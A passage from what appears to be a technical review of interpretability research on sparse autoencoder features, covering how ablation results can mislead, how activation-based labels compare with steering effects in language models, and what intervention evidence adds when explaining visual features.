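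Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen give a similar explanation for their joint result, which is that the model can use the other two features when one is turned down. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the outputs.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that what looks like compensation for an ablation comes from an opposing part of the model that was active all along, rather than one that switches on in response. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score for "true", and a later component reads its output and subtracts 2, for a total of 3. Deleting the first component removes both contributions, so the score falls by 3. Someone who expected a fall of 5 would think the model had repaired part of the damage.

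One study tested whether later components in a model switch on only when an earlier signal becomes weak enough. It used four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer. The researchers weakened that signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed. If a component switches on only below some signal strength, its contribution should stay level and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 worked against it. The study covers one task and uses neurons and directions in the model's weights, so SAE features may behave differently.

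Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a component to zero isn't always a neutral way to remove it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on true statements and 4 on false ones, so that 6 favours neither answer. Zero is well below even the value for false statements, so setting the neuron to zero pushes the model strongly towards "false". Setting it to its average is generally better but can still favour one answer on a particular prompt. SAE features should have this problem less often, because they are zero on most tokens. The problem could still affect a feature that fires almost everywhere, like the "climate change" feature that Ronge and colleagues found.

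### Why the most damaging ablations can mislead

Researchers often rank features by how much ablating each one worsens the model's text predictions, then study the top-ranked features. If these features reflect something important in the model, as one would expect, a second SAE trained on the same data from a different random initialization should find them again.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the reverse in several models. They counted a feature as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the second SAE. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

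The cause is massive activations, a small number of extremely large values that many language models produce at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the models in this study, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE must reconstruct that direction accurately, but it can combine different features to do so.

Suppose the large direction is (1, 0) and the SAE has to produce (12, 0). It could use two features with decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 10:

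$$10\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 10\,(0.6,\,-0.8) = (6,\,8) + (6,\,-8) = (12,\,0)$$

If two features contribute (6, 8) and (6, −8), their second components cancel and the sum is (12, 0). Ablating either feature halves the first component and adds a second component of size 8 that was never in the model's activity. The damage can be severe even if neither feature means anything by itself. In a space with more dimensions, another SAE's features could cancel along a different axis, which is why these features don't recur across SAEs.

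To check this explanation, the researchers removed only the part of each feature's contribution that lies outside the large direction. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from ablating the whole feature. Most of the damage therefore comes from breaking the cancellation, so it can't confirm any label the feature has.

The choice of ablation matters here too. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation with zero in GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 recurred. When they instead replaced it with other positive values of the same feature, and only where the feature was active, 83% of the new top 50 recurred. The improvement was smaller in some other models.

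This fault was severe in SAEs that limit the number of active features without penalizing large activations, but in SAEs with the penalty described at the start of this report, 95% to 100% of the top 50 recurred in every model the researchers compared. The fault was also absent in the two Gemma 2 models, probably because a single direction dominates them less.

For an existing SAE, a simple remedy is to exclude from the ranking any feature whose decoder direction has a squared cosine similarity of 0.01 or more with the large direction. This excluded at most 4% of active features in each model, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, the average damage from ablating a top-50 feature fell to about an eighth, so the largest ablation effects had come largely from the excluded features.

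The corrected ranking also found better features for changing behaviour, though interventions on them still often failed. The researchers chose five features from each top 50 and tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" without changing its preference in a control sentence. Features from the original ranking never achieved this in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen2.5-7B, while those from the corrected ranking did so 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, features from both rankings worked in about 65% of cases.

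## How often activation labels match intervention effects in language models

People who steer a feature chosen by its label assume that a description of what activates the feature also describes what it does. Several studies of language models have found that how often this is true depends on which features they test and what they count as a match. In the most direct comparison, the activation label and the feature's effect had the same meaning for about three in ten features. Labels predicted effects much better when researchers picked features that track the topic of a whole text.

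### Neuron labels in 2023

In an early test, Huang and colleagues checked OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways, which they call the observational mode and the intervention mode.

In the observational mode, a label means that a neuron fires on everything that fits the label and on nothing else. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. It also judged whether the label covered other text on which the neuron fired. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the text that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the text on which the neurons fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

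In the intervention mode, the researchers swap neurons' values between runs, as in their example about years. In another task, GPT-2 XL completes "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". Swapping the neurons whose labels refer to time expressions should change the verb's tense.

Changing a single neuron rarely has much effect, so the researchers tested groups. For concepts such as numbers, verbs, times and places, they ranked neurons by how confidently their labels matched the concept, swapped the values of the top few per cent, and counted how often the answer changed as expected. They compared these groups with randomly chosen neurons and with neurons whose activations best separated the relevant words from the other words in the test prompts.

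On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones. Only the labels about numbers did better than chance. Neurons chosen directly by their activations had far more effect. In the first layer, the 20% with the strongest correlation accounted for 80% of the total effect.

So the activations contained information about which neurons mattered, but the written labels omitted it. The comparison somewhat favors the activation method, which chose neurons using the same words that appeared in the test. The researchers also found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect label for one neuron could not have passed. Later studies examined the same question with SAE features.

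### Scoring a label by its effects

Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which tests an output-side label in roughly the way that detection tests an input-side one. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature steered. A second model reads each continuation and estimates how probable the label is as a description of what the steering added:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{steered text}) - \log p(\text{label}\mid\text{normal text})\right]$$

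If the second model gives the label a probability of 0.4 after reading the steered text and 0.1 after reading the normal text, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.4, to the score. A score near zero means steering had no visible effect matching the label. Stronger steering has more visible effects, so scores are comparable only between interventions of similar strength.

Features that are easy to describe from their inputs did not have the clearest effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) summarizes the earlier result as a weak negative correlation, on average, between activation-based labels and features' causal roles. The feature that promotes words about reputation fits this pattern.

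Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for ways to label a feature's effect on the model's output using less compute. One method, which needs no input text, multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and lists the tokens with the highest results. Another, called TokenChange, amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose probabilities change most. A language model writes a label from either list. Labels written from activating text were better for predicting activations than labels written from these token lists, but worse for identifying steered text. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best labels overall.

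### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measured how closely individual features are tied to the model's input or to its output. They started with a list ℓ of the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most, computed with the logit lens, the matrix method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used.

For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in the list:

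$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer the feature with a coefficient of ten times the largest activation on that prompt. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest as the next word. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

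$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank makes little difference to the output score. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so a token ranked tenth keeps 99.996% of its probability. The score is therefore close to the probability that steering gives to the best token in the list.

The researchers computed input and output scores for 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, for a total of 2,600 features in the 2B model and 4,200 in the 9B model. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. A plot of the two scores shows that most features had at least one score near zero and only a few scored high on both, but the paper gives no count.

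A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no recognizable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its decoder direction favours "hair", and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

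Even features with high input and output scores can have unexpected effects when steered. One feature in layer 18 activates on "contact", which is also the token its direction favours most, but steering it produced text full of the word "lenses". "Lenses" is lower on the list of favoured tokens, so it counts towards the output score. Features with high input scores tended to produce words that commonly occur next to their top token rather than the token itself.

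Neither score uses a written label. The input score is high when the words that activate a feature are also the words its direction promotes, so a feature that fires reliably on a well-defined topic could still score zero if it promotes different words. The results are therefore evidence that features often promote different tokens from the ones that activate them, but they don't show that the labels are wrong.

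Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a similar division by depth without running any text through the model. They compared each feature's encoder weights with the model's input tokens and its decoder direction with the output tokens, and counted how often the best-matching tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama 3.1 8B, coherent groups of input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost vanished after the first third of the model. Coherent groups of output tokens were almost absent at first, but more than half of the features in the last layer had one. In the two Gemma models, which use the same token vectors for input and output, both measures were high at each end of the model and low in the middle.

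Liu and Deng tested whether the output tokens a feature's direction points to are meaningful by ablating features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they chose 100 features whose output tokens formed a coherent group. They paired each with a feature that had no coherent group but fired at the same position and had a similar effect on the vector's length. Ablating the coherent feature changed the score of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and the measure. When a feature's direction clearly points to a group of tokens, then, intervention usually confirms the connection. But only about a quarter of features in the Gemma models passed the test for a coherent group of output tokens.

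### Choosing features by what they do

If many features have little influence on the tokens in their lists, steering should improve when researchers leave those features out. Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the resulting texts. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no real difference.

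That test is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is more independent. It gives each feature a target concept based on an existing label. A language model then rates the steered answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. A low score can therefore mean that the label was wrong or that steering damaged the text.

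| Method, on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without a filter, in the run by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is roughly right relative to the originally published scores. The filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 relative to their own unfiltered run. Some of the two- to threefold improvement therefore comes from differences between the original run and theirs, such as the instructions sampled.

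Filtering by output score may not work equally well elsewhere. *From Input to Output* reports that it did slightly worse overall than not filtering in a test on 500 pairs of concepts and features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A filter based on separate descriptions of each feature's inputs and outputs did 23% better than no filter. The researchers mention several differences from the original study that could explain why filtering by output score didn't help, including model size, the judge and the rule for choosing the steering coefficient.

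### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang and colleagues studied this question at the level of whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. These covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. For each SAE, they averaged automated interpretability scores over 1,000 features and AxBench scores over 100 features.

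They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This version of the formula ignores ties. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that agreement is no more common than disagreement. The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

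The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with 520 or more active features per token. It also varied by SAE design. The estimate for Gated SAEs was negative, but there were only 18 of them, so the true value could easily be zero.

These comparisons are between SAEs, so they don't show which of two features in the same SAE is better to steer. An SAE could get a high average interpretability score from features that are easy to label but do nothing when steered, and a high average steering score from different features.

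Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer well. They measured how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next word, using the k most probable tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

They ranked features by how much this quantity changed, in either direction. The measure uses neither the label nor any list of tokens that the feature should promote. Selecting features this way still raised the average AxBench score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. Selecting by output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255 respectively, so here the output score did help on the 2B model.

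One explanation is that many features with poor steering scores have little effect when amplified, rather than an effect that differs from their labels. The size of the improvement is less certain because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

They report that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among these better features, with a τ of −0.07. But this figure relates interpretability to the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's score, not to the score after selection. Suppose a less interpretable SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE is still better for steering, but its score rose by 100% and the other's by 200%. In data like these, interpretability could still correlate positively with the final score while correlating negatively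 with the percentage gain. The result does show that a high interpretability score does not predict how much an SAE will benefit from selecting features.

### Comparing both labels of the same feature

*From Input to Output* measures most directly how often a feature's input and output sides agree in meaning. An AI agent wrote an input-side label, an output-side label and an explanation of how the two are connected for each of 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each of five layers. It then revised them for up to ten rounds.

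Each of the three has its own score. For the input side, a language model writes prompts that fit the label and should activate the feature, as well as near misses that should not. Let A be the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and B the share of near misses that leave it off. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

This score tests a written label, unlike the input score of Arad and colleagues. If A = 0.9 and B = 0.6, the score is 0.72, but the label fails because both shares must be at least 0.8.

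For the output side, the researchers amplify the feature in text that already activates it and record how much each possible next token's score changes, Δ(v). They keep the 30 tokens that rise most and the 30 that fall most. A judge model then decides which of these tokens the label covers:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{covered, rising}}\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{\text{covered, falling}}|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{\text{all rising}}\Delta(v)}$$

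Suppose the rises add up to 10, and tokens that fit the label "affectionate words" account for 7. If the judge decides the label also covers "fierce", which fell by 1, the score is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6, above the passing mark of 0.5. Subtracting the falls lowers the score of labels so broad that they cover words the feature suppresses.

The functional score is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the proposed connection between inputs and outputs. A score of 4 is a pass.

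The first drafts averaged 83.3% on inputs and 32.5% on outputs. After revision, the averages rose to 93.3% and 69.5%, and the share of features that passed all three tests rose from 8% to 80%. On a subset of 100 features, labels from TokenChange averaged 27.8% on outputs, compared with 66.7% for the agent's. TokenChange did worst in the first layer and best in layer 24. Output-side labels evidently need more work than input-side ones, although the agent had an advantage because it could change the prompts and the strength of the intervention between rounds.

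For 215 of the 250 features, both the input-side and the output-side label passed. The researchers sorted these features into three classes:

| Class | Relation between the two labels | Example | Share of the 215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | They express the same core concept | Fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks" | 29.3% |
| Shift | They express different concepts with a link that the evidence supports | Fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" | 63.7% |
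| Break | Both are well supported, but no link is established | Fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" | 7.0% |

Shift and Break together make up 152 features (70.7%). A language model assigned each feature to a class, and the authors reviewed its choices. Two authors also independently classified a sample of 40 features and agreed on 28 (70%). That is well above chance for three classes, but the boundaries between the classes are clearly hard to draw.

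The result also depends heavily on the instructions to the model, which say that a broad topical association isn't enough for Equivalent. Many of the Shifts therefore involve closely related concepts. For example, the paper counts as a Shift a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended", "enacted" and "statutes". Someone who steered it using its public label, about legislative codes and statutes, would probably get what they expected. The paper also counts as a Shift a feature that fires on the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", an effect that would be hard to predict from its public label, about isolation and individualism.

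The share of features with misleading labels is somewhere between the 7% with no apparent connection and the 70.7% with any difference in meaning, depending on how much precision the user needs. The sample leaves out 35 features for which at least one label failed, and these could be harder to describe or less consistent.

### One wrong label or two right ones

The paper introduces its approach with an example feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely" when amplified. The label "cat" would describe what activates this feature but not what amplifying it does, which leaves open whether the label is wrong.

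An auditor who wants to know when a text mentions cats can rely on the label "cat". "Cute" would be a worse label for this, because the feature might stay off for a cute puppy. Someone who wants to change the model's tone needs "cute" and would be misled by "cat". Both labels are true, as with the feature for business competition that promotes talk of war, and an error arises only when someone uses the activation label to predict an intervention's effect, or the effect label to predict when the feature activates.

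"Cat" may also correctly describe both the feature's activations and its effects. Language models predict the next word, which seldom repeats the current one. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" feature, the model wrote "school", apparently because the later layers processed the text as if "primary" had just appeared. Amplifying a cat feature could likewise strengthen the model's representation of a cat, and "cute" might then become more likely because it often appears near "cat". The feature would have no separate affectionate meaning, and calling it a Shift would reflect which words occur together in English more than what the feature represents.

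The scores in *From Input to Output* can't easily separate these cases because they measure changes in the next token in text that already activates the feature, where a cat is already present. A better test would be to steer the feature on an unrelated prompt, such as a question about tax forms, and read several sentences of the answer. If the model starts to discuss cats, "cat" is a good label for the output too. If it describes the tax form as cute but never mentions an animal, the feature needs a second label for its output.

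The functional account is meant to cover this, for example by describing the feature as one that makes the model write affectionately about cats. It is a stronger claim than the two labels taken separately, and the evidence for it is often weaker. A functional score of 5 requires strong and specific support. When the researchers raised the pass mark for that score from 4 to 5, the share of features passing all three tests fell from 80% to 16.4%.

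### Features whose labels do predict their effects

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) obtained a much better match by choosing features and labels differently. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which each feature of Gemma 2 9B fired. They labeled a feature with a tag if a high share reliably predicted that a post had the tag. No language model wrote or interpreted the labels.

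They considered only tags that occurred at least 50 times, removed features with output scores below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches. Then they steered each feature on 20 instructions from AxBench and, for comparison, asked the model to include the concept. This is a demanding comparison because the model was trained to follow instructions.

For features chosen this way, ratings for including the concept were close to those for prompting, while for random features with their public labels the gap was large. Overall scores, which also count fluency and following the instruction, remained below those for prompting but matched LoRA, a light form of retraining, on several forums. Removing the output-score filter made the results only slightly worse. Even without evidence from interventions, then, matching activations to tags was enough to find features whose effects mostly fit their labels.

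Steering added the labeled concept to the texts, but it could also make the model ignore the instruction. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With a "China" feature turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave that answer full marks for the concept and zero for following the instruction.

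Some low ratings were judging errors. Steering an "ornithology" feature produced a biography of Walt Disney as a mousy-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave it zero for the concept. Other low ratings probably do reflect inaccurate labels. Steering a feature labeled "equipment" filled advice about environmentally friendly holidays with suggestions about shoes.

These results conflict less than they seem to with the finding that 70.7% of features differ in meaning between their two sides. Jørgensen and Hansen selected a small number of the best matches from SAEs with about 131,000 features, while the 70.7% figure comes from features sampled from several layers without looking for a match. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose labels that describe whole posts. A post about baseball contains related words throughout, so a feature that fires on many of its tokens will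 often fire just before another baseball word. AxBench measures only whether the answer includes the concept, so the tourism feature that promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai" might well pass as "tourism" there, even though it would count as a Shift in the other study.

Part of the improvement came from the choice of features, not the new labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen kept the original public labels, their selected features still steered better than random ones. They had also tuned some settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums to raise the ratings for including the concept, but they held out layer 17 and the other four forums. They couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with an existing set of SAEs, so the method may depend on the model or the SAE.

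### Effects that change with the context

Every score so far is based on the assumption that a feature has one effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by ablating the same feature in many contexts and comparing the results. The experiments used one layer of Gemma 2 2B and three types of SAE.

They distinguish two feature roles, named by analogy with programming. A value-like feature is tied to a particular piece of information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. They identified value-like features by searching for those needed to change which country the model gives for a city. For pointer-like features, they used four tasks, including copying random words and applying rules about invented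 categories, and kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples. The translation task mixes the two roles, because the prompt sets the language but the model has to supply the word.

Ablating the selected pointer-like features hurt performance more than ablating control features with similar activity in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. In one SAE, ablating nine pointer-like features together reduced accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine controls left it at 93.6% on average.

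For each feature, the researchers then recorded how ablation changed the score of every token in the vocabulary. This gives one vector of changes, **Δ**, per context. Their main measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of the n contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\frac{\mathbf{\Delta}_i\cdot\mathbf{\Delta}_k}{\|\mathbf{\Delta}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{\Delta}_k\|}$$

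A value near 1 means that the feature has nearly the same effect everywhere, apart from its strength. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word, and ablating it lowers only the score for "apple" in one prompt and only the score for "car" in another. The two vectors of score changes are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0, even though the feature helped the model copy a word in both prompts.

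Almost no feature had a consistent direction. Among pointer-like features, 3 of 239 did, counting a feature once for each task and SAE in which it appeared. Most of the others had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for. Among value-like features with enough data, 25 of 10,632 had a single consistent direction, and between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied in a more limited way, within a few dimensions or around a stable average.

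These figures probably overstate how much the meaning of an effect changes. The vectors cover all 256,000 tokens, while a label such as "France" concerns only a few. Ablating a feature could lower "France" in every context, but the similarity would still be low if the side effects differed each time. The results also come from one layer of one model, and many features were active in too few contexts to draw any conclusion.

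Tests based on lists of tokens will probably miss some accurate labels. The label "copies the word that followed this phrase earlier" could describe a feature's effect correctly in every prompt, but the feature would get a low output score under Arad and colleagues' method because the promoted word would change each time. A similar problem affects features that act mainly by redirecting attention. Liu and Deng identified many of these from the model's weights, and ablating them changed where the next layer attended far more than ablating matched features did. Such roles may partly explain why features in the middle layers had low input and output scores, since a feature can affect the model's computation without favouring any particular words.

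## Testing which evidence helps explain visual features

Several visual properties usually appear in the same parts of an image, so two features can have almost identical heatmaps and top examples but represent different things. Gu, Beattie and colleagues show such a pair in *From Activation to Intervention*. Both features fire on the same parts of similar birds, but one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. To measure how much each kind of evidence helps a language model work out what a feature responds to, the study gives the model different combinations of evidence and scores each combination on the same task.

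### Turning an edited feature into a picture

Gu and colleagues studied DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two image models that turn pictures into vectors but can't generate them. An intervention on SDXL Turbo changes the picture it generates. For DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, the researchers needed a second network, an image decoder that rebuilds a picture from the vectors of its patches.

The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features on the patch vectors from each model's next-to-last layer. To edit a feature, they selected the smallest set of patches that accounted for at least 80% of its total activation, with a minimum of four, and multiplied its activation in those patches by a factor γ. Surkov and colleagues made the same kind of edit in SDXL Turbo, where the strength β corresponds to γ − 1. If the activation is 3, setting γ to 0 subtracts three times the feature's decoder direction, and setting it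 to 4 adds nine times that direction. The edited vectors then passed through the model's last layer, and the image decoder drew the result. Because the researchers added only the change from the edit to the original vectors, errors in the SAE's reconstruction didn't alter the picture.

For one bird feature, the examples suggest pale tail feathers, but they also fit a certain tail pose, a prominent tail or a bird in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which supports the colour label.

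*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) is a precedent for this idea. It previews the effects of features learned from image embeddings, and reports that many features have one explanation that fits both what activates them and what they cause, but it doesn't give a rate.

### Two similar photographs

In the test, GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, receives evidence about a feature and must choose which of two new photographs activates it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Researchers earlier gave people similar tests. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants chose between two photographs after seeing either real or synthetic reference images. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a version that shows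 nine images with the highest activations and nine with the lowest.

Gu and colleagues made the choice hard by requiring the two photographs to be more alike overall than 99% of random pairs. They also required the feature's activation on one photograph to be less than 15% of its activation on the other. The photographs came from two bird datasets (NABirds and CUB), one car dataset, and ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object. Using two image models with each of these four datasets gave eight settings, each with 5,000 pairs (five for each of 1,000 features).

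### What each kind of evidence adds

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3 on two collections and the average over all eight settings.

| Evidence given to the evaluator | NABirds, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average of eight settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written label based on the top examples | 62.8 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
| Top examples with heatmaps | 66.3 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Top examples and interventions | 68.2 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
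| Top examples and low-activation examples | 73.0 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| All of these images | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.7 |

Low-activation examples helped more than interventions in every setting. Adding them to the top examples raised accuracy by 5.0 points on average, while adding interventions raised it by 0.8. Low-activation examples also take much less compute, because the researchers have already recorded the activations and don't need an image decoder.

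Low-activation examples are the photographs that activate a feature least, which for a rarely active feature means an activation of zero. They differ from weakly activating examples, which show the less typical inputs on which a feature still fires. In a collection of bird photographs, even one that doesn't activate the feature shows a bird, so it can rule out labels such as "bird" or "wing". In ImageNet, such a photograph might show a teapot, which rules out very little. This probably explains why low-activation examples added 3.9 to 6.9 points on birds and cars but only about 2 on ImageNet.

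Interventions still added 1.0 point on average when the evaluator already had top and low-activation examples, and they helped in seven of the eight settings. Some of that gain may come from a heatmap instead, because the evaluator's instructions mention one for the full set of evidence but not for top and low-activation examples alone. If the smaller set had no heatmap, restoring it could account for part of the 1.8-point improvement on NABirds.

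A percentage based on 5,000 pairs is uncertain by about 1.3 points either way, and by more if the evaluator tends to get all five pairs for a feature right or all five wrong. Using the same pairs for every combination removes some of this uncertainty when comparing them. The repeated small gains from interventions are therefore more convincing together than individually. The 6.7-point gain from low-activation examples on NABirds is too large to be chance.

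ImageNet with DINOv3 is the exception, as interventions lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4% with top examples alone and from 76.9% to 76.2% with low-activation examples as well. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broader categories make the photographs easier to tell apart, which could explain a small gain but not a loss. The SAE for this setting had the largest reconstruction error of the four trained on DINOv3, so its decoder directions may be less clean. Some edited pictures may also have misled the evaluator by correctly showing an effect that differs from what activates the feature.

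### What a written label leaves out

The evaluator did better with top examples than with a label the same language model wrote from them. To see how much information is lost in writing a label, the researchers took 200 features from NABirds with DINOv3 and presented each combination of evidence either as images or as a one-sentence label written from those images.

| Evidence | As a written label | As images |
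|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Top examples and interventions | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Top examples and low-activation examples | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| All three | 67.1 | 72.9 |

Low-activation examples improved the written labels by 4.4 points, so they do more than let the evaluator match a test photograph to a similar-looking example. Interventions added 3.5 points when the evaluator used the full set of images, but nothing when it used the corresponding labels. A single sentence may be too short to hold the extra detail, or the evaluator may use visual similarities that it can't put into words. Someone searching thousands of features by label has only the labels, which scored 67.1%, so on these figures interventions would not have helped them once low-activation examples were available.

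The way active patches were displayed also affected accuracy. In another experiment with 200 features, top examples gave 70.6% accuracy with coloured heatmap overlays and 67.0% with contours marking the active patches. Adding interventions to the contours raised accuracy to 70.5%, about as much as switching to overlays did. When both displays included interventions, the overlays' advantage shrank to 1.6 points.

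Top examples with overlays scored 66.3% in the main test but 70.6% and 63.4% in the two smaller ones, all on NABirds with DINOv3. Accuracy evidently depends a lot on which features are sampled, so only comparisons within one experiment are reliable.

Two common automatic scores would not have revealed these differences. Across the four combinations of evidence, the CLIP similarity between a label and the active parts of images stayed between 0.202 and 0.204. The overlap between the region a segmentation program finds for the label and the region where the feature fires stayed between 0.232 and 0.248. Gu and colleagues suggest that the programs behind these scores are unreliable on fine details, such as the markings that distinguish bird species.

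### Does the edited picture show the feature?

An edited picture is useful evidence only if the edit increases or decreases the feature as intended. The researchers checked this by passing each picture back through the image model and measuring the feature again. Edits to single patch features moved the activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, but the evaluator's instructions described every picture as showing a reduced or increased activation.

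The failure could happen in the model's last layer, in the image decoder or when the model reads the new picture. Another experiment, on features of the class token, which summarizes the whole picture, shows how much can change during these steps. The decoder can't make a picture from that token, so the researchers used gradients to find patches and patch features that influence it and edited those.

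At one strength, an edit that followed the raw gradient raised the target feature by 342.5 inside the model. But after the decoder generated the image and the model processed it again, the feature was 18.5 below its value for the unedited reconstruction. An edit of the same size, built from the decoder directions of 256 patch features, raised the target feature by 99.8 inside the model and by 33.9 after the same steps. Such combined edits moved class-token features in the intended direction 87.0% of the time, so the low figure for single patch features isn't a fixed limit of the method.

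The image decoder may also add details of its own. It is a version of the design in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and uses only the last layer. The paper's results for rebuilding ordinary pictures correspond to a typical error of about 11% of the full brightness range for the standard last-layer design, compared with about 4% for a version that combines 23 layers. The last layer evidently leaves out some detail, which the decoder has to fill in.

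The decoder's training encourages it to fill gaps with realistic detail. *RAE-AR* (2026) describes the usual training method, which rewards a decoder when its output matches the original pixels, looks similar to the original, and is classified as real by a second network trained to distinguish rebuilt pictures from real ones. Suppose white tails usually occurred with dark heads in the training photographs. The decoder might then darken the head whenever an edit whitened the tail, even though the feature concerned only the tail. Comparing the edited picture with an unedited reconstruction removes decoder effects that appear in both, but it wouldn't remove this darkening, because the edit triggers it.

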